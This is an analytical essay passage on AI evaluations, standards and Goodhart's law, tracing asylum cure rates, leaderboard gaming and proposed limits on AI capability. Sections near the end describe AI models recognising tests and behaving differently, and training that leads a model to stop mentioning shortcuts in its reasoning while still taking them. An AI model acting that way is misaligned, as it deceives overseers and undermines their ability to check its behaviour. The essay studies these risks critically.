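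Abdu and Jacobs define a standard as a technical procedure that experts in the relevant field have agreed on, usually under a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Most standards are voluntary, so they depend on people accepting them as legitimate. Standards bodies earn that acceptance through voting rules, balanced representation and procedures for handling objections. In other industries, the standard comes first and an evaluation checks whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs say that in AI, companies and researchers release evaluations before anyone has agreed on a standard, and people then use the evaluations as standards.

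They think confusing evaluations with standards serves political purposes. Standards seem neutral, expert and universal, so an evaluation that people mistake for a standard does too. Its developers then look like experts in the subject it is meant to measure. OpenAI, for example, presents its evaluations as part of its leadership on child safety, bias and elections, which are not mainly questions of computer science. Because there are many tests and little agreement about which to use, a company can also choose the ones that suit it.

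Governments have adopted the same language. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work. Abdu and Jacobs also discuss US Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He compared AI with cars and aeroplanes but said the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping the industry's own experts at the centre of it.

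The essay is convincing about how companies talk, but less so about the effects of that talk. Its evidence is mostly public statements, which can't show that a regulator would have acted differently if companies had used other words. Amodei's testimony can also be read more charitably, because the science of testing AI really was immature, and a rule that relies on bad tests may be worse than a short delay. Abdu and Jacobs concede that companies have captured ordinary standard-setting too, and that from around the 1980s some firms formed small private consortia that skipped the wider consultation. They also say that governance by evaluation is not itself the problem. They want governments to agree on standards before choosing evaluations, and to give a say to people who understand the harms and to the people affected.

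These companies grade themselves, and Porter's engineers in the Corps also calculated their own ratios, but outsiders forced the Corps towards uniform methods that it had not chosen. Many AI companies publish evaluations that nobody forced on them, which counts against Porter's claim that experts accept numbers only under pressure. American accountants, who set their own standards to forestall the regulator, may be a better parallel. An AI company that expects regulation has a similar reason to offer its own tests first. Abdu and Jacobs work from the history of standards and do not draw the parallel with accountants.

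Regulators can't wait for perfect tests, however, and they may still learn more from a flawed evaluation than from a company's assurances. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) start from this position in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*. Since August 2025 the EU has required companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and the paper examines how much evaluation the EU can justify requiring. EU law requires any such measure to be proportionate. An evaluation must be suitable, meaning that it gives at least some useful information about a legitimate concern. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test would work equally well. Finally, its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

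Suppose one test for help with biological weapons takes a month of laboratory work and another takes two days of expert questioning. The EU could not justify insisting on the longer test if both were equally good at detecting dangerous models, but it probably could if the shorter one missed half of them. A regulator needs to know how informative each test is to choose between them, and Mougán and colleagues say that methods for making such decisions are lacking. They warn that without such methods regulators have more room for value judgements and may demand too little or too much.

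This only partly answers Abdu and Jacobs. Proportionality gives a regulator a reason to reject a useless test, whoever designed it, but it doesn't settle which harms are worth testing for or who should decide. Mougán and colleagues do point out that explicit methods would also constrain the regulator, which is easy to miss in a debate about self-serving companies. Porter's account applies to officials as much as to engineers. The Commission has to defend its demands to companies and courts, so it has its own reasons to want a rule it can cite.

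### A common limit for rival companies

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules, cautious companies get left behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

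It did suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens. If the correct tokens in a two-token passage got probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, their geometric mean is the square root of 1/64, or 1/8, so the perplexity is 8. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

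Perplexity is appealing because it can still measure progress after models have outgrown most benchmarks. OpenAI has published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this logarithm has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, by 0.156 a year compared with about 0.022. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to drop by about 2% a year and now drops by about 14%.

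Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called the logarithmic version of perplexity, known as loss, an excellent research tool. His main objection is that loss measures a model only after the first stage of training. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code, and can make it much more capable. A limit based on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its stronger o3 model. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, while o3 scored 149.

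Kaplan also thinks that a company could easily game the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit might make AI more dangerous by pushing companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise argues that monitoring and the share of development work done by AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

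These objections seem strong enough to rule out using perplexity as the only measure. But Kaplan's alternatives are harder to define, and the evidence against OpenAI's measure relies on an index that Anthropic calculates itself.

AI companies can each measure perplexity in their own way, much as the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation each measured a dam's benefits in its own way in the Kings River dispute. Neither Porter nor the companies have made this comparison. OpenAI measured its perplexity on code from its own private codebase, so a rival can't reproduce the figures. Even on the same text, two companies could get different results by splitting it into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of about 5.7 and looks better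 only because it splits the passage into more tokens. The companies could fix this by scoring per character on a shared text, but they would have to agree on the text, and a company whose model was trained mostly on code would presumably prefer a different one from a company whose model was trained on more novels.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing a number that would restrict them both, and Kaplan has offered to collaborate. The Corps and the Bureau were fighting over who would build a dam, and each wanted a number that justified going ahead. The two companies may therefore find it easier to agree, although each would still gain from a limit that stopped the other first. But the agencies eventually had outside supervisors who pushed them towards uniform methods, and OpenAI has not named anyone to do that job.

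## How does Porter's thesis relate to Goodhart's law?

Porter's thesis explains why an institution adopts a number, while Goodhart's law describes what happens to the number afterwards. The law holds that a measure loses its value as an indicator once people use it as a target or for control. Kaplan's worry that a company could game a limit on perplexity is an example.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

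The economist Charles Goodhart made the remark that became Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, depending on which kinds of bank deposit are included. According to Goodhart's own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country tended to choose the measure whose relationship with incomes had been the most stable so far. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures that countries had chosen as targets. Goodhart joked that any statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation, and he never expected people to use it seriously.

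This can happen without anyone cheating. In the early 1970s, according to the Bank of England's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a narrow measure of British money mostly behaved as expected, while a broad one grew persistently faster than the equations predicted. The paper traces the problem to a 1971 banking reform that changed how banks behaved. Another Bank paper, *A transactions demand for money*, reports that the old equations failed to forecast with any accuracy after the reform. Officials could no longer rely on money's past relationship with the rest of the economy, even though they could still count the money correctly.

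The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about audits of British universities. One of her examples is the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student. Her version applies to any measure, including those that were never part of a statistical forecast.

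The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea independently, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says he probably did so first. According to Campbell's law, using a social indicator to make decisions gives people a reason to corrupt it and also distorts the activity it tracks. One of his examples is a scheme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped showing what the pupils knew, and the pupils spent lessons on answers that were useless anywhere else. Campbell's version is the closest to current worries about AI benchmarks, which concern both misleading scores and wasted or harmful work.

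### Why neither idea implies the other

DARPA's speech programme fits Porter's thesis but isn't much of an example of Goodhart's law. Distrust of the field led DARPA to insist on scores, but a neutral referee ran the tests and speech recognition did improve. The teams presumably tuned their systems to the tests to some extent, but not enough to make the scores worthless.

Goodhart's law can apply without the distrust that Porter describes. Monetary targets seem to be an example. Goodhart says central banks chose their measures because these had predicted incomes well, and he doesn't mention hostile outsiders who demanded them. A simpler example is a researcher who tries many versions of a program on a private test and keeps the one with the best score. That score will tend to overstate how well the program works, even if everyone trusts the researcher and nobody asked for a number.

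In *The Quantification Trap* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht combines the two ideas into one process. He says that people who run complex organisations need a shared language, so they turn situations into numbers. The numbers feel objective, which gives them authority, and eventually people treat them as real things to maximise. Recht cites Porter for the turn to numbers and finds complaints about Goodhart's law almost trite. He is more puzzled that people who know about the trap stay in it. Part of his answer is that counting has large benefits as well as drawbacks. He also blames computers, which measure people constantly and can automate a decision only after somebody has left out whatever doesn't fit into data.

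The point about computers adds something useful to Porter, since most of his cases predate cheap computing. But the process Recht describes starts from a need to communicate, which exists even among people who trust one another, so it can't explain why some experts keep their discretion and others lose it. The post is also short and has no detailed cases. DARPA's programme suggests that people can maximise a score for years without falling far into the trap.

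### Porter on corrupted measures

Porter has himself written a good deal about gaming. In the 1996 article, he describes how the US tax authorities respond to loopholes by issuing volume after volume of new regulations, which tax accountants then look for ways around. His preface to the 2020 edition of *Trust in Numbers* discusses the corruption of citation counts. His most detailed case, in *Funny Numbers* (Porter, 2012), is cure rates in nineteenth-century mental asylums.

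The story begins with a physician's distrust of a reported cure rate. In 1789 a House of Commons committee was deciding what to do about the madness of King George III. Francis Willis, a clergyman treating the King, was said to have cured nine patients out of ten for 27 years. The committee asked Richard Warren, one of the King's physicians, whether he would want evidence for this besides Willis's own word. Warren replied that he certainly would.

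By the 1830s asylums were publishing tables of how many patients were admitted, died, or left cured, improved or unimproved. Officials used the tables to compare institutions, and each cure gave donors and legislators another reason to fund asylums. Asylum doctors argued that the fair test was the cure rate among new cases, since years of neglect had made many long-standing cases hopeless. In the United States that rate rose to about 90%. Maximilian Jacobi, at the Siegburg asylum in Germany, suspected that English asylums got their high rates by discharging patients as cured before they had recovered.

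Cure rates then fell, and by the end of the century they were below 20% in some of the largest asylums. In 1877 Pliny Earle, of the Northampton asylum in Massachusetts, reexamined the early figures. Samuel Woodward's asylum at Worcester had reported unmatched success, but he had calculated cures as a percentage of patients discharged and left out everyone who died there.

The choice of denominator can greatly change the cure rate. Suppose an asylum admits 100 patients, and a year later 45 have left recovered, 5 have left unrecovered, 20 have died and 30 are still there. Woodward's method, which counts only patients who left alive, gives 45 cures out of 50, or 90%. Including the deaths gives 45 out of 70, or about 64%. Including everyone admitted gives 45 out of 100, or 45%.

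Earle also found that very few asylums had corrected their reports for relapses. He admitted that he hadn't either when he ran the Bloomingdale asylum in New York three decades earlier. One of his patients had entered the asylum 59 times in 29 years, and the staff had discharged the patient as recovered 46 of those times.

Gaming explains only part of the decline. Judges were sending asylums people who had spent years in prisons or barns and were close to death, which lowered the cure rate however anyone calculated it. A poorhouse that transferred a dying inmate to an asylum could record a discharge, while the asylum had to record a death. Asylums wanted to stop counting patients who arrived very ill and died within weeks, which was reasonable but would also have made their cure rates look better. Officials checking the figures had to tell honest corrections from self-serving ones, even though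 both could look the same on paper.

From the late 1860s, asylum doctors tried to agree on common categories of disease and criteria for a cure. Porter says this proved impossible, partly because asylum directors didn't control whom they admitted or discharged. The Franco-Prussian War also cut off French asylum doctors from their Prussian colleagues.

Porter calls it "thin prescription" when officials judge a person or institution by a few numbers, or ideally one. They do this to prevent special pleading, but it makes each calculation worth fighting over. He also points out that people on the spot know more than a distant official about both the work and the accounts. So the ignorance that makes an official want a number also makes it hard to notice when somebody has corrupted it. This is probably the strongest connection between Porter's thesis and Goodhart's law.

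### Gaming in AI tests

AI companies can also choose which results to count. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

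Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and chance in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points around the same true level. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations, or 20 points, too high. With five variants the average error in the top score is about 12 points, and with one it is zero. On the chess-style scale that such leaderboards use, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. A company could therefore appear slightly ahead of an equally good rival that submitted only one model.

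In practice some variants are better, so part of the winner's lead is real, and fresh votes after release should gradually correct the rest. But the method has the same flaw as Woodward's, which is that the published figure can mislead even when every individual result is accurate, because the people who benefit from it decided what to leave out.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel scandal. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over. A model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

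Needham and colleagues (2025) measured the first part of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test example as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

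Those models are now old, but the ability to recognise tests makes any apparent improvement in behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose a newer model misbehaves less in a test than an older one did, but its output also states more often that it is being tested. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, but the lower rate of misbehaviour alone wouldn't show how much safer the newer model would be in real use.

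Training could also hide bad behaviour from people checking for it. Suppose a company penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or just to stop mentioning them. Say that before the penalty it took 40 shortcuts in 100 tasks and mentioned 30 of them, and that afterwards it takes 35 and mentions 10. Mentioned shortcuts have fallen by two-thirds, but the total has fallen by only an eighth. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would overestimate the improvement. This kind of gaming could occur even if no employee were trying to fool anyone.

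Machine-checked proofs are much harder to game, even though the rules are fixed and public. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. A sceptic can rerun the check without trusting the person or AI that wrote the proof. This is nearly pure mechanical objectivity. Unless the checker has a bug, a proof passes only if it proves the formal statement.

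A gap remains between the formal statement and what people wanted. Suppose an engineer wants proof that a program sorts lists, but the statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. The engineer can close the gap by requiring that the output also contain the same items as the input. Getting the statement right still takes judgement, but outsiders can inspect it, and once it is right they don't have to worry about how an AI system found the proof. But nobody knows how to write a comparable statement for "this model is safe to release".

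### Do the remedies need the trust that was missing?

Together, Porter's thesis and Goodhart's law suggest an argument that neither Porter nor Goodhart makes in full. Outsiders demand a number because they distrust insiders' judgement, and they want the rule to be fixed and public so that insiders can't bend it. But insiders who know the rule can game it. Common remedies are to keep the test questions secret, change the test often or have experts weigh several measures together. Each remedy gives someone discretion over which questions to ask, when to change them or how much each measure should count. So the remedies seem to need the kind of trust that outsiders lacked when they demanded a number.

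Some of Manheim's advice on designing metrics supports this. He recommends secret metrics as an effective defence against gaming, but warns that secrecy makes people doubt whether a system is fair and tends not to last, because participants work out what earns rewards. A manager whose own performance depends on the results may also leak the details. He also suggests choosing the weights on different measures after everyone has acted. This makes gaming risky, since a gamed measure may end up with no weight, but the choice of weights can look like favouritism and sometimes will be.

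Randomisation is harder to reconcile with the argument. Suppose a regulator publishes 10,000 tasks and draws 200 of them by public lottery after a company has finished training its model. If the company had taught the model the answers to 500 tasks, and the model could solve 60% of the others, its expected score would be about 62%. If the company had known the 200 tasks in advance, it could have scored 100%. The lottery prevents most of the gaming without giving anyone discretion over the draw.

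But an AI company could easily train on all 10,000 tasks. Only a far larger pool, or a program that generates new tasks, would make this impractical, and somebody would still have to decide which kinds of task to include. Manheim adds that random weights fit the real goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and that people may think them unfair. A lottery also doesn't help if a model recognises every task in the pool as a test. Neither does using several measures, which Manheim says is no help if one trick defeats them all.

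Some remedies add a rule. Chatbot Arena could require companies to publish the scores of every variant they test, just as asylums could have been required to include deaths in their statistics. Neither rule would require much discretion. But as the tax code shows, people may respond to a new rule by finding another loophole, and the rules grow more complicated. Manheim also suggests using a metric as a minimum standard instead of something to maximise, so that people have less reason to raise their score once they pass. This reduces the overall pressure but concentrates what remains at the threshold. The Army Corps of Engineers needed only a benefit-cost ratio above one, which gave it a strong reason to raise the ratio of a project at 0.95. Manheim's own example is a legal limit on the working hours of airline crews, which airlines came to treat as a target.

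The argument is therefore too strong. Outsiders can sometimes fix a number with a lottery or another rule, and when a remedy requires discretion, they can have someone other than the company exercise it. Manheim similarly thinks people will more readily accept weights chosen after the fact if a party that isn't directly involved chooses them. People who distrust an AI company may be willing to let an independent evaluator use its judgement to write secret questions, since the company would then not be assessing itself.

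Independence from the company may not be enough. Goodhart warns that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation to do so. A government institute whose reputation depended on AI going well would be similarly tempted. It may be better to involve someone who would gain from finding a fault. An outside evaluator uncovered the cheating in Texarkana, and in a later scheme in Seattle the watchdog was the teachers' union, which was hardly neutral but had good reason to look. The railways played a similar part for the Corps, and people could follow their objections without trusting their motives. This works only if critics can see the evidence. When a company redacts it, as Anthropic did with much of METR's, the public has to trust the evaluator.

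Gasser and colleagues go further and ask who checks the tests. They want evaluators with different incentives, and regular independent reviews of whether each test still tracks what its designers wanted to measure. Warning signs include a sudden increase in near-perfect scores, leading models that become hard to tell apart, and rising scores without matching improvements in real use. The reviewers should also treat a test that stops working as evidence about the companies and models that made it fail. If test questions have leaked into training data, for example, replacing them won't fix whatever let them leak. This is a better plan than waiting for each benchmark to fail and then building another.

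Their diagnosis is less reliable. They say that models adapt to an evaluation directly, while it is going on. A model can recognise a test as it happens, but taking a test doesn't normally change the model's parameters. For that to happen, developers have to use the results, or leaked questions, in later training. This matters because rules can bind developers, for instance by requiring them to keep test questions out of the training data and to let someone check.

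Gasser and colleagues also propose that every major evaluation framework carry a sunset clause, under which it expires unless someone shows that it still works. Because expiry is automatic, it is hard for a regulator to keep an outdated test through inertia. But someone must still judge whether to renew the test, and a company that scores well on it will have a reason to argue for keeping it.
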